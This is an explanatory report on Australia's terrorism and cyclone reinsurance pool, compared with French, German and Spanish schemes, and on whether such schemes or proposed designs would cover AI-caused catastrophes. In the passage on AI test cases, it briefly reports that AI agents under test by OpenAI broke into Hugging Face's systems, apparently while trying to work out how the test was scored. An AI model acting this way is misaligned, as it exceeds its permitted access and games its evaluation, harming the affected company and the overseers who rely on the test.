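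If an attack falls within a policy's exclusion but the minister does not declare it, the policyholder has no cover. The Lloyd's Market Association's *NMA2984A* (2025), a standard clause for Australian policies, keeps the exclusion in full force for anything other than a declared incident. The Act sets no deadline for a declaration. French and Spanish policyholders can claim without a declaration.

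### Why insurers join a voluntary scheme

Insurers don't have to buy terrorism reinsurance from ARPC, but those that don't must still pay their policyholders after a declaration, from their own capital or any private reinsurance they have. ARPC had 231 reinsurance agreements in June 2025, six more than a year earlier (ARPC, 2025). Its customers include overseas insurers, Lloyd's syndicates and captives, which are insurers that large firms own to insure themselves.

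The law gave insurers three months to adjust. ARPC had to compensate them, even if they had bought no reinsurance, for claims that the override created on policies in force on 1 July 2003 or sold before 1 October 2003. For policies sold from that date, ARPC protects only insurers that have paid for cover.

The Act also gives those insurers an advantage after the worst attacks. If losses are too large for the scheme, the minister sets a "reduction percentage", which scales down what insurers owe their customers. For policies sold since October 2003, the reduction applies only if the insurer has reinsured its liability with ARPC. With a 30% reduction, an insurer facing A$500 million of claims would owe A$350 million if it had ARPC reinsurance, and would recover everything above its retention. Without that reinsurance, it would owe the full A$500 million and recover nothing from ARPC.

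Private reinsurance could not easily replace the scheme. The Treasury reviewed the scheme six times between 2006 and 2021, and each time it found too little terrorism insurance on sale on reasonable terms. ARPC says the private reinsurance available worldwide for Australian terrorism risk would not cover a large but plausible attack.

An insurer that covers only rural warehouses might still decide that it doesn't need ARPC, even though ARPC charges much less for reinsurance outside the cities. Insurers that join must cede all their eligible policies, so they can't use ARPC only for their city towers.

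### The layers

In June 2025 ARPC could pay about A$13.7 billion in terrorism claims. The money comes in this order:

- **Insurers' retentions.** Each insurer first pays part of its own claims. ARPC puts the total for the industry at between A$100,000 and A$200 million a year, depending on which insurers have losses.
- **ARPC's deductible.** ARPC pays the next A$350 million of a year's losses from its own fund.
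- **Retrocession.** Private reinsurers pay the next A$2.15 billion.
- **The rest of ARPC's fund.** This was A$1.16 billion.
- **The Commonwealth guarantee.** The federal government pays the next A$10 billion.

The table applies these layers to three invented annual losses, after policyholders' deductibles. It assumes that insurers' retentions reach A$200 million.

| Who pays (A$ million) | Band of losses | Loss of 300 | Loss of 3,000 | Loss of 20,000 |
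|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 0 to 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| ARPC's deductible | 200 to 550 | 100 | 350 | 350 |
| Private reinsurers | 550 to 2,700 | 0 | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| The rest of ARPC's fund | 2,700 to 3,860 | 0 | 300 | 1,160 |
| Commonwealth guarantee | 3,860 to 13,860 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Policyholders, through reduced claims | over 13,860 | 0 | 0 | 6,140 |

Like the Consorcio, ARPC has built up a fund over many years, but it also buys a lot of private cover. In 2024–25 this retrocession cost A$59.6 million, about 14% of its terrorism premiums. At that price, ARPC would break even on average only if losses used up the whole layer about once every 36 years, ignoring partial payouts. ARPC still buys the cover, subject to a value-for-money check, because it protects the fund and makes a call on taxpayers less likely. The scheme also aims to involve private companies as far as possible.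 The programme had 45 reinsurers, all with credit ratings of A- or better.

ARPC bought less reinsurance for 2026, citing its assessment of the risk, market conditions and the protection it already had from the Commonwealth guarantee. ARPC (2026) announced in February that reinsurers would pay up to A$2 billion once its own losses passed A$500 million. Life Insurance International reported that ARPC had approached 35 reinsurers.

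The change is smaller than Bolivar suggests in *Brokers face new questions over rarely tested exclusion clause*, which presents it as a shrinking cushion in a year with two declared attacks. Both programmes end when ARPC's losses reach A$2.5 billion, so ARPC has only taken back the lowest A$150 million of the reinsurers' layer. On the A$3 billion loss in the table, ARPC would now pay A$800 million instead of A$650 million. If its fund were the same size as in June 2025, the scheme's total capacity would be about A$13.5 billion.

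### When the guarantee is not enough

Australia caps what policyholders receive as well as what the state pays. If the minister expects the Commonwealth's payments to exceed A$10 billion, the declaration must include a reduction percentage. For the A$20 billion loss in the table, and if every affected insurer has reinsurance with ARPC, it would be

1 − 13,860 / 20,000 = 30.7%.

A shopkeeper with a valid claim of A$1 million would receive A$693,000. The insurer would not owe the difference, so a very large attack could not bankrupt it with claims the state no longer funded. French insurers would face that danger if the French state capped its guarantee.

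The minister would have to choose the percentage while losses were still uncertain. ARPC advises on the choice and has commissioned computer models to help. Two estimate blast damage, and one estimates the effect of releasing a chemical or biological agent in central Sydney, Melbourne or Perth. But first estimates can still be badly wrong, as the Consorcio's first estimate was after the Valencia floods.

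The minister can later lower the percentage but not raise it. Suppose the A$20 billion loss is first estimated at A$17.3 billion and the minister sets a reduction of 20%. Insurers then owe their customers A$16 billion. Their retentions, ARPC's fund and the retrocession cover A$3.86 billion of this, leaving A$12.14 billion. The Commonwealth would probably have to pay all of the remainder, because the section of the Act that creates the terrorism guarantee sets no maximum. The A$10 billion figure appears only in the rule on when the minister must reduce claims.

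A cautious minister would therefore set a high reduction percentage at first. If it were 40%, the shopkeeper would get A$600,000, then another A$93,000 when the minister lowered the percentage to 30.7%. This protects taxpayers, but businesses would have to wait for part of the money when they most needed it.

As with Extremus, victims of a later attack could receive much less for the same damage, because the A$10 billion test includes payments for earlier incidents. The Act does not say that the count starts again each year. If the first attack had already cost the Commonwealth A$8 billion, only A$2 billion would be left before the minister had to reduce claims from the second. The minister could not recover anything by increasing the reduction for the first attack.

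### Pricing by postcode

The minister directs ARPC on what to charge for terrorism reinsurance. The charge is a percentage of the premium that an insurer collects on eligible policies, and the percentage depends on the property's postcode. The table shows the charge for three policies, each with a premium of A$50,000.

| Tier | Location | Rate | Charge on the policy (A$) | ARPC's income, 2024–25 (A$ million) |
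|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Centres of major cities | 16% | 8,000 | 82.6 |
| B | Urban areas of cities, usually with more than 100,000 people | 5.3% | 2,650 | 244.6 |
| C | Everywhere else | 2.6% | 1,300 | 85.9 |

The insurer owes this money to ARPC, and customers usually pay it as part of their premium, not as a separate charge. On 1 July 2026, according to Bolivar, 30 postcodes on the edges of growing cities moved from tier C to tier B, and seven moved the other way. If the tier C policy in the table covered a building in one of those 30 postcodes, its charge would have doubled to A$2,650.

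Given ARPC's rates, its A$413 million of income implies that its members collected about A$8.4 billion in premiums on eligible policies, which suggests that they cover a large part of the commercial market. City centres accounted for about 6% of those premiums but 20% of ARPC's income.

The tiers are a compromise between GAREAT's single price for the whole country and a separate price for each building. The owner of an office tower in central Sydney pays about six times as much as the owner of a country warehouse with the same property premium. But the landlord of a foreign consulate pays the same rate as the owner of an ordinary office next door. As in France, owners of buildings that burn easily also pay more for terrorism cover.

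This method ties ARPC's income to the price of ordinary insurance. Its terrorism premiums rose 60%, from A$259 million in 2020–21 to A$413 million in 2024–25. ARPC attributes the latest rise to higher commercial insurance premiums, which can go up after storms or fires even if terrorism has become no more likely. Conversely, Australia raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024, but the tier rates were still the same two years later.

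### What the Commonwealth receives

ARPC paid the government A$90 million in 2024–25, or 22% of its terrorism premiums. This was more than twice the share that the German government first received from Extremus. The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes describes ARPC's payments as fees and dividends for the terrorism guarantee.

If all A$90 million were the price of the guarantee, it would cover the expected cost as long as attacks used up the full A$10 billion less than about once in 111 years. This again ignores smaller calls on the guarantee. But part of the money has another purpose, because the Act lets the minister require payments that stop ARPC from gaining an unfair advantage over private reinsurers through its guarantee and its income tax exemption. Dividends are also a return on what the state already owns, and they slow the growth of the fund that pays claims before taxpayers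 do.

### Martin Place, Bondi and Perth

Ministers have declared three terrorist incidents since 2003. The first was in December 2014, when a gunman took hostages in the Lindt Café in Martin Place, Sydney. The siege cannot have cost ARPC much, because the corporation describes a cyclone in 2025 as its first major loss.

The second was the mass shooting at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025. Treasurer Jim Chalmers declared it a terrorist incident two days later, in the Australian Government's *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance (Declared Terrorist Incident—Bondi Beach) Declaration 2025* (2025). In *Declaration of terrorism incident* (2025), the Insurance Council of Australia told businesses that they could now claim under their policies' normal terms. Chalmers's declaration does not mention a reduction percentage, and ARPC confirmed that it was zero, according to Gallin (2025).

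The attack led to 38 insurance claims, with a final cost of A$570,542. Bolivar takes these figures from an Insurance Council report, which also found that local businesses suffered about three-quarters of the losses and that insurers settled almost 80% of claims within six months. The average claim was about A$15,000. ARPC paid nothing because the losses were too small to reach the pool. As in Paris in 2015, gunmen attacked people and did little damage to buildings.

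The declaration still mattered to a shop or restaurant whose policy excluded terrorism, because its insurer could otherwise have refused to pay. So the override can help customers even when insurers do not need the reinsurance behind it. It also makes insurers pay small terrorism claims themselves, even on policies that excluded terrorism.

The third incident was an attempt to bomb a crowd in central Perth on 26 January 2026. The Australian Government's *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance (Declared Terrorist Incident—Perth CBD) Declaration 2026* (2026) is dated 18 March, seven weeks later. Nobody was hurt, and ARPC expected no insured losses (*Perth CBD incident on 26 January 2026 declared*, 2026). The delay did no apparent harm, but a similar delay after a destructive attack would leave businesses unsure whether they had cover.

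### State-sponsored terrorism

In November 2025 parliament extended the scheme to state-sponsored terrorism by changing the definition of a terrorist act, according to ARPC's *Australian Government updates terrorism insurance framework with new legislation* (2025). Private reinsurers accepted the wider cover in ARPC's 2026 retrocession.

This should make it less important to establish whether attackers were working for themselves or for a foreign government, but it does not entirely remove the problem. The minister cannot declare an act of war to be a terrorist incident, so after sabotage by another country's agents, the government would have to decide whether it was terrorism or war. That decision would determine whether businesses could claim, and the government would also have to consider how calling the sabotage "war" would affect its relations with that country.

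### A second pool for cyclones

Insurance in northern Australia is expensive, and sometimes hard to find, because of cyclones. In 2022 parliament added a cyclone pool to the terrorism law, and ARPC began operating it on 1 July. The pool reinsures homes, blocks of flats and small businesses against wind, rain, storm surge and flooding from a cyclone. The terrorism pool exists mainly to make cover available, but the government also wanted the cyclone pool to make cover cheaper.

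| | Terrorism pool | Cyclone pool |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers cover | A minister's declaration, with no deadline | Notice from the weather bureau, after which ARPC must make a declaration within 24 hours |
| Must insurers join? | No | Yes, apart from some small ones |
| Who sets the price | The minister | ARPC, with a review by an independent actuary |
| Basis of the price | A share of premium, in three tiers | The property's cyclone risk, with lower margins where the risk is high |
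| State guarantee | A$10 billion | A$10 billion a year |
| If that is too little | The minister scales down claims | The minister must raise the guarantee |

The last row shows the most important difference. If ARPC warns that it can't meet its cyclone claims, the minister must set a new limit high enough to pay them all. The Commonwealth therefore has an unlimited obligation, as the French state does for terrorism. The law doesn't explain why parliament did not copy the reduction percentage. One possible reason is that households would find it hard to accept a 30% cut in the money to rebuild their homes.

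Insurers must pass all their cyclone risk to the pool unless the minister directs them to keep some of it. A small insurer can stay out, but if it reinsures one eligible policy with ARPC, it must reinsure them all. All insurers required to join had done so by the end of 2024. In December 2025 the pool covered about 3.2 million properties, for annual premiums of A$653 million, according to ARPC (2026).

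The pool's pricing rules help to explain why parliament made joining compulsory for insurers. ARPC has to charge enough over the long term to cover claims and expenses, including any money the Commonwealth has paid under the guarantee. Within that total, it must keep premiums as low as possible for properties at medium or high risk, and charge low-risk properties about what a private reinsurer would. A private reinsurer's price includes a profit margin that ARPC doesn't need, and ARPC uses that money to reduce premiums for the riskier properties. If insurers could leave, private reinsurers could slightly undercut ARPC on low-risk properties, and ARPC would lose the money that funds the reductions.

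ARPC's prices still vary a lot with location, unlike Spain's surcharge. In June 2025 insurers paid ARPC an average of A$2,254 a year for a house in the Pilbara, on the north-west coast, A$684 in Townsville and A$134 in Brisbane. ARPC also gives discounts for work that makes a building safer, such as protection against high winds. Because premiums are much larger than in Spain, a discount can give owners in the north a real reason to do the work, if their insurers pass it on.

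Taxpayers help to keep these premiums down. ARPC charges nothing for uncertainty or for the use of capital, since the guarantee replaces the capital a private reinsurer would need. Premiums should eventually repay any payments under the guarantee, so the Commonwealth is in effect promising to lend to the pool in bad years. The Commonwealth could still lose money if cyclones became worse than ARPC expected and the government would not let premiums rise.

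### The first large cyclone losses

Cyclone Alfred weakened below cyclone strength before it reached land in early 2025, but it still caused damage across south-east Queensland and northern New South Wales. In its annual report, ARPC estimated the final cost of claims on the pool at A$1.86 billion, nearly three years of premiums. This reduced the pool's net assets to minus A$734 million. ARPC still expected to have enough cash, because it would pay the claims gradually while new premiums came in.

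In July 2026, Libatique (2026), in *Cyclone Alfred drives record $1.335bn loss for reinsurance pool*, put the loss at A$1.335 billion, which is lower than the earlier figure but still a record for the pool. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. The following season cost much less. Libatique, in *ARPC's 2025-26 cyclone tally is in*, reported a preliminary cost of A$267 million for nine cyclones, including an A$72 million margin for uncertainty.

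ARPC expects the pool to be in deficit about as often as in surplus, because claims should be below premiums in about four years out of five and far above them in the fifth. Unlike the Consorcio, the pool had less than three years to build reserves before its first large disaster. It could start without a large fund only because the Commonwealth backed it.

### What the reviews have found

Insurance has become cheaper in the areas that the government most wanted to help. ARPC compared quotes from January 2025 with those from before the pool opened, and found home insurance up to 39% cheaper in northern centres such as Broome and Townsville. Quotes for small businesses were 31% lower on average. Other costs, including building work, rose over the same period, so the cyclone part of the premium must have fallen by more.

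ARPC has an interest in reporting such results, but the competition regulator, the ACCC, also found that the pool had reduced premiums in high-risk areas (Libatique, 2026, *Cyclone pool cuts premiums in high-risk areas, ACCC finds*). Insurance costs were still rising for most Australian households. The pool can do little about that, because most households are in areas where cyclone risk accounts for only a small part of the premium.

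The Act required the Treasury to begin another review of both pools after July 2025, and then at least every five years. In its August corporate plan, ARPC (2026) said it would work with the government on any recommendations that ministers accepted. The earlier reviews examined whether private insurers could cover terrorism risk again. This time the Treasury also has to consider a pool that private reinsurers would struggle to replace at the same price, because they would need to earn a return on their capital.

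The government could expand ARPC's remit again without a new law, because the Act allows it to add functions by regulation. The terrorism guarantee covers everything ARPC owes except cyclone claims, so on the Act's wording a third peril would share that guarantee unless parliament created a separate one. A large loss from the new peril could then use up some of the A$10 billion, and the minister would have to start reducing payouts on terrorism claims sooner.

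## Whether the four schemes would pay for a catastrophe caused by AI

All four schemes could pay for a terrorist attack in which the attackers used AI, but they would almost never pay for an accident caused by an AI system. Terrorism cover depends mainly on what the attackers wanted to achieve, so their use of AI makes no difference unless a scheme excludes that type of attack, as Australia's does for computer crime.

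### Four definitions of terrorism

| Scheme | Source of the definition | What the attackers must want | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAREAT | French penal code | To seriously disturb public order through intimidation or terror | The insurer |
| Extremus | Its own policy | To achieve a political, religious, ethnic or ideological goal | Extremus |
| Consorcio | Spanish law | To subvert the constitutional order or spread terror, among other aims | The Consorcio |
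| ARPC | Australian Criminal Code | To advance a political, religious or ideological cause, and also to intimidate the public or coerce a government | A minister |

Australia's definition is the hardest to meet because the attackers must have both intentions. The *Criminal Code Amendment (State Sponsors of Terrorism) Act 2025* applies the same test to attacks by foreign states. The attack must also cause one of several kinds of harm, such as killing someone, seriously damaging property or seriously disrupting an electronic system.

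The French definition of terrorism is broader than the German and Australian ones because it doesn't require a political cause. Suppose a gang uses AI to take over a chemical plant's controls, demands a ransom and blows up the plant when nobody pays. A French court could call this terrorism if it found that the gang had set out to disturb public order through terror. Extremus and the Australian minister would have to treat it as ordinary crime, because the gang only wanted money.

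Spain's criminal code contains the aims in the table. For insurance, the 2004 regulation on extraordinary risks has a shorter definition of terrorism: violent action meant to destabilise the political system or to cause fear and insecurity. When the cause is political or social, the Consorcio can ask courts and public authorities about the facts, according to *Extraordinary Risk Coverage*, the insurer Línea Directa's copy of the official policy clause.

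Every definition requires someone to have intended to cause harm or fear, so an accident meets none of them, however large the loss.

The terrorism definitions are harder to apply when an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to reach a goal, deliberately does damage that no person wanted. The German insurers' association limits terrorism to "acts of persons or groups of persons", in a definition that WTW quotes because Austria's pool also uses it. Australia's definition refers to "the person taking the action", which also suggests a human attacker. French and Spanish criminal law punishes people and organisations, not software. A court would therefore probably decide that an AI system's own goals do not count. Even if they did, the agent would need a political goal or a wish to frighten people, and an agent that does damage while pursuing an ordinary task has neither.

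### Damage, cyberattacks and contamination

Each scheme also limits the kinds of loss it covers, so it may not pay for every loss caused by terrorism. In France and Spain, business interruption cover generally depends on physical damage. Germany's Extremus also insures some losses from threats and power cuts. Australian policies can cover income lost because the owner can't use a building.

Losses without damage can be large. WTW reports that cleaning up after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, cost about £12 million, while local businesses lost around £115 million. According to ARPC's *Analysis of Identified Gaps in Australia's Terrorism Insurance Environment* (2020), simple attacks overseas with knives, guns and vehicles have exposed the same gap in insurance cover.

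Cyberattacks are the biggest gap in the Australian scheme. A minister could be required to declare a cyberattack a terrorist incident, since the legal definition includes serious disruption of electronic systems. But the Australian Government's *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance Regulations 2003* (2003) exclude a policy from the scheme to the extent that it covers loss from computer crime. ARPC's chief executive, Christopher Wallace, said in Insurance News' *Mind the gap* (2020) that he believed the scheme would not pay for the damage if attackers interfered with a building's control system and caused a fire.

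The owner's private policy would probably not pay either. Asia Insurance Review's *Commercial property at risk from cyber attacks* (2020) explains that the policy's terrorism exclusion would stay in force, leaving the loss largely uninsured. If an accidental malfunction of the control system had started the same fire, the owner could usually claim under ordinary fire cover.

In its 2021 review, the Australian Treasury considered closing this gap. This would have meant removing the computer-crime exclusion and overriding insurers' own exclusions for cyberterrorism, according to iTnews' *Treasury examines cyber terrorism insurance cover*. The review kept the exclusion. It found that there was no clear market failure, that the risk of attack was low, and that terrorist groups lacked the technical skill to threaten the country, according to Insurance News' *Terror pool warns of cyber gap as attack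 threat grows*.

The finding about skill looks weaker now that AI agents can break into companies on their own. ARPC has also modelled a large cyberattack on facilities in one Australian town and estimated losses of more than A$10 billion. But it told WTW for the 2026 survey that it was not considering any new cover.

France's penal code lists computer offences among the crimes that can count as terrorism. If terrorists started a fire by hacking a control system, a French insurer would probably have to pay for the damage. The Spanish clause covers terrorism only when it causes events "violently". An explosion that hackers set off would probably qualify, but a quiet shutdown of a computer network might not. In Germany, coverage depends on the exclusions in Extremus's policy.

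AI could also help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons. WTW warns that it could teach them how to assemble an attack, although they would still have to get the materials. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks together made up less than 0.3% of terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2018.

France is the best prepared for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, because its compulsory cover includes them. Australia's scheme covers chemical and biological attacks but not nuclear ones. The Spanish clause excludes losses from nuclear energy and doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons, so the Consorcio should pay if terrorists use those weapons to damage insured property. A German company near a chemical plant would need to check whether its Extremus policy covers contamination as well as blast and fire.

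### Injuries and lawsuits

A terrorist who used AI to develop a contagious disease could kill many people while doing little damage to property. GAREAT and Extremus would then pay little, because they mainly cover property and the income that depends on it. France's separate victims' fund would compensate the injured and the families of the dead. In Spain the Consorcio would pay on life and accident policies. Extremus's chief executive, Jörg Stapf, told WTW that German life, health and accident insurance does not exclude terrorism, so private insurers would carry those losses without the federal guarantee.

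Victims might also sue the company that developed the AI system, but none of the four schemes would pay any damages the company owed. GAREAT, Extremus and the Consorcio mainly provide first-party cover, which pays policyholders for their own losses. Australia's scheme includes some liability cover, but only for people who own or occupy property. Its regulations exclude separate policies for product liability, professional indemnity and directors' liability, the policies an AI developer would be most likely to need.

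*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in private insurance. An AI system may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, or a product that failed, and a different type of policy can apply in each case. The terrorism schemes mostly cover losses in which AI was an attacker's tool. If a product failed by itself, the victims have to rely on ordinary insurance or lawsuits.

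### Four test cases

The table shows how each scheme would apply to four cases, assuming the event happens in the scheme's own country, the victim has a suitable policy and the loss is larger than any deductible. "Wording" marks results that follow from the law or policy terms. "Interpretation" marks results that an insurer, a minister or a court could reasonably dispute.

| Case | GAREAT | Extremus | Consorcio | ARPC |
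|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to plan a bombing that damages a chemical plant | Yes (wording) | Yes (wording) | Yes (wording) | Yes, after a declaration (wording) |
| A state-backed group uses AI to disable a power grid: damage to the grid's equipment | Probably (interpretation) | Possibly (interpretation) | Possibly (interpretation) | Probably not (interpretation) |
| The same attack: lost income of businesses without power | Only if their policies cover a supplier's loss (interpretation) | Possibly, up to a low limit (interpretation) | No (wording) | Probably not (interpretation) |
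| An AI agent causes a physical accident that nobody intended | No (wording) | No (wording) | No (wording) | No (wording) |
| AI agents break into a company's systems and destroy nothing physical | No (wording) | No (wording) | No (wording) | No (wording) |

**The chemical plant.** The explosion would still be ordinary terrorism if the attackers had used AI to choose the target and design the bomb. Even Australia's exclusion for computer crime should not apply, because the bomb caused the loss.

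Payouts would differ more for the plant's neighbours. If toxic gas contaminated a nearby warehouse, a French insurer would pay to decontaminate it. If the police closed an uncontaminated warehouse for two weeks, its owner could claim in Australia if the policy covered loss of access. Spain's Consorcio would pay nothing, because the warehouse had suffered no damage.

A cyberattack on the power grid that burned out transformers would give the grid's owner a claim for physical damage. But a factory elsewhere that lost €5 million of income in the blackout would get nothing from the Consorcio, which excludes failures of outside power supplies. Extremus might pay part of that loss if its policy covered the cyberattack and the attackers had a political purpose. In Australia the computer-crime exclusion would probably rule out both claims. The involvement of a foreign state also makes payment to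 the grid's owner less certain in all four countries, because the attack might count as war.

Suppose an AI agent that runs a factory's cooling system makes a mistake, and the factory explodes. The owner's ordinary fire and explosion cover would normally pay, unless it excluded losses caused by AI. Injured people could sue the owner or the AI's developer. If the losses were too large for private insurers, none of the four state guarantees would pay.

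Spain's scheme covers a longer list of perils, but the list does not include industrial explosions or software failures, because private insurance normally covers accidents of that kind.

The list could still cover some other harms from AI. If a fake video made with AI set off a riot, the Consorcio should pay for burned shops, because it covers riots whatever started them. The four schemes would rarely pay for an AI accident, but the Consorcio might if an AI-controlled police drone crashed into a house, because the clause covers acts of the security forces without requiring them to intend the damage.

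In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and concluded in August 2026 that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face is American, but a similar company in any of the four countries would have had no claim on that country's scheme. The agents had no political purpose, did not set out to frighten anyone and caused no reported physical damage. Even if a terrorist group had ordered the same break-in, the lack of physical damage would have ruled out most claims. Cyber insurance would be more likely to pay for investigating the attack and repairing the systems.

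### When nobody knows who acted

After an AI incident, investigators may have to find out whether an agent malfunctioned or followed instructions, and who gave any instructions and why. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Investigators could take much longer if a hostile government controlled the agents and hid the evidence. Stapf told WTW that state-linked attackers, unlike other terrorists, rarely claim responsibility.

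Uncertainty about the attacker matters least to customers in France, where one policy covers a fire whether or not terrorists started it. The insurer then has to find out whether it can recover the money through GAREAT. But this protects customers only if ordinary fire cover includes AI accidents. Leung and colleagues report that some insurers are adding AI exclusions to liability policies. If French property insurers excluded fires caused by AI, their customers might have to prove terrorism to get paid.

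In Spain, the private insurer and the Consorcio could each wait for evidence that the other should pay, as could the private insurer and Extremus in Germany. If a German company's property policy excludes terrorism and it has no Extremus policy, it is paid for an accident but not for an attack.

Australian businesses would have to wait for the minister's declaration, which has no deadline. The declaration for the Bondi shooting took only two days, but investigators knew much more about that attack than they might about an AI agent of unknown origin.

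The 2025 law on state sponsors of terrorism only partly solves this problem. An attack counts as a "state terrorist act" only if the attacker is on an official list of state sponsors, or belongs to an organisation on it. To add a foreign body, the minister responsible for the federal police needs reasonable grounds to believe that it supported or encouraged a terrorist act aimed at Australia, and the foreign minister must agree in writing. Listing a state for the first time after a cyberattack would therefore require the government to attribute an attack and accept the diplomatic consequences.

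A state may not need to be on the list, because the law kept the ordinary definition of terrorism alongside the new one. An attack by an unlisted state could still meet the ordinary definition if the attackers wanted to advance a political cause and intimidate the public. Lawyers could argue over whether it did, which could also cause delay. The minister can't declare an attack a terrorist incident if satisfied that it was an act of war.

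ARPC's *Cyber War and Terrorism* (2020) describes a proposal by an international forum of terrorism pools, Britain's Pool Re and the Geneva Association to use the term "hostile cyber activity" for cyberattacks that fall between terrorism and war. The term could help insurers write clearer policies without first deciding whether a foreign state's attack was terrorism. But it would speed up payment only if those policies covered hostile cyber activity, and it would not help if an AI system attacked without anyone telling it to.

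Investigators may never find out who acted. An insurer that relies on an exclusion usually has to prove that it applies, so a property insurer that could not prove terrorism would probably have to pay for a fire as if it were an accident. In Germany, Spain and Australia, the private insurer would then have no claim on the terrorism scheme. Private insurers could therefore bear the full cost of a very large loss with an unknown cause, even if the real cause was terrorism.

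## What each design would mean for AI catastrophe cover

None of the four schemes would pay for a catastrophic accident caused by AI, so several researchers have proposed schemes built for that purpose. Most would make AI companies and private insurers pay first, leaving the state to cover the worst losses.

### The main proposals

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a three-tier scheme for the United States. Developers of the most advanced AI models would have to buy private liability insurance, which pays what a company owes to people it has harmed. An industry pool would absorb losses that recur but are not catastrophic. The federal government would reinsure extreme losses.

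*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state indemnify AI developers directly against disasters too large for any insurer. A company that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay the state a fee for each training run. Trout prefers this indemnity to state reinsurance because the company that creates the risk pays the fee itself. Under a reinsurance scheme like ARPC's, a developer that became safer would pay less only if its insurer passed on the saving.

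*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, for losses that insurers could still carry, and requiring them to insure that liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests requiring about $2 billion of cover or more, but only from the few leading developers.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Developers would insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Catastrophe bonds would add some private money, though probably not much, since they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. New liability rules would determine who owes what, and the state would back the private layers. The model is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear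 accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers the next $13 billion, and the government comes last.

The think tank CSIS also prefers the nuclear model, but would build the backstop in stages. Its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* would start with a national database of AI incidents, because Congress can't sensibly set the size of a guarantee without data on losses. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers coped without it. The government would pay no claims in that case, but a guarantee is valuable even in years when it pays nothing, which is why Extremus and ARPC pay for theirs.

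Some of these authors have an interest in the outcome. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The CSIS report recommends licensed AI auditors, and its funder, Fathom, is a non-profit that promotes them.

The proposals draw mainly on American nuclear and terrorism law, as does *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article that takes Price-Anderson as its model. The lessons from France, Germany, Spain and Australia are therefore mostly inferences from how those schemes work. Where a proposal draws the lesson itself, it is named.

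### A few developers instead of many property owners

The comparison with terrorism insurance is weakest on who is insured. The four schemes mostly insure property owners, who can do little about whether terrorists attack their city. Most AI proposals would insure developers, who decide how thoroughly to test a model, how to guard it and whether to release it. Cover that makes a developer careless could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, whereas a careless building owner mostly adds to the cost of an attack.

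But developers without insurance also have too little reason to be careful, because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. A company worth €50 billion loses the same amount whether its accident costs €60 billion or €600 billion. Trout argues in his 2025 article that compulsory insurance can give developers more reason to be careful if the insurer inspects its customers and charges careless ones more. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers and bases premiums partly on their inspections of power plants. Cyber insurers, by contrast, competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce security, according to research by Schwarcz and Wolff cited by CSIS.

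A pool of a few developers also spreads very little risk. In Gurney's example of GAREAT, one Lloyd's syndicate paid €750,000 of a €500 million loss. Five developers sharing the same loss equally would pay €100 million each, probably just as customers and investors were turning against the whole industry.

Adding the businesses that use AI would give the pool many more members, but their reliance on the same few providers would limit how much this spreads the risk. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could cause claims from a large share of the members at once. Leung and colleagues say it is also hard to decide which companies belong in such a pool.

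A country could instead insure the victims, as the four schemes do. Every property policy could cover damage from AI accidents, with a surcharge like Spain's. Millions of policyholders would then share the cost, and victims would not have to prove that a developer was at fault. But the surcharge would not make developers more careful.

Charging developers a flat tax instead would hardly help. Trout's example is the American oil-spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel. He expects funds of this kind to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The scheme would do better to pay victims quickly and then recover what it could from the developer responsible.

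### A capped or unlimited guarantee

With a guarantee like France's, an AI scheme could promise to pay every victim in full. The French guarantee covers insured property, so the value of that property limits how much it could have to pay. Claims against an AI developer have no similar limit. Leung and colleagues treat the largest possible loss from a failure of a widely used model as unbounded, because the number of companies using such models is large and growing.

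A German or Australian cap would protect taxpayers and make the guarantee easier to price. Losses above the cap would fall on victims, who, unlike Extremus's customers, would not have chosen the cover and might never have used the product that harmed them. Australia's method of cutting all claims by the same percentage would be much harder to accept for lifelong medical care than for a damaged shop. An AI scheme could reduce this problem by paying for injuries before property damage. Without any scheme, though, victims of a bankrupt developer might receive even less.

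The law could also cap what the developer owes. In his 2024 paper on liability, Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps what developers can pay, so victims would gain from a legal cap well above what developers own, provided developers had to insure up to it. He doubts that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would scale back their work instead. He sees that as a drawback because he wants to keep premiums affordable and encourage innovation, but a legislature that feared a catastrophe might welcome the slowdown.

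### Voluntary or compulsory cover

The history of Extremus suggests that voluntary cover would attract too few developers. Trout expects overconfidence to be a particular problem in AI, because the most successful companies may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. The developers that did buy cover might include some that knew of a problem in their own models.

A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance could also fail if insurers didn't sell enough of it, because developers who couldn't comply would have to stop work. Trout spoke with insurers for his 2025 article and reports that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million.

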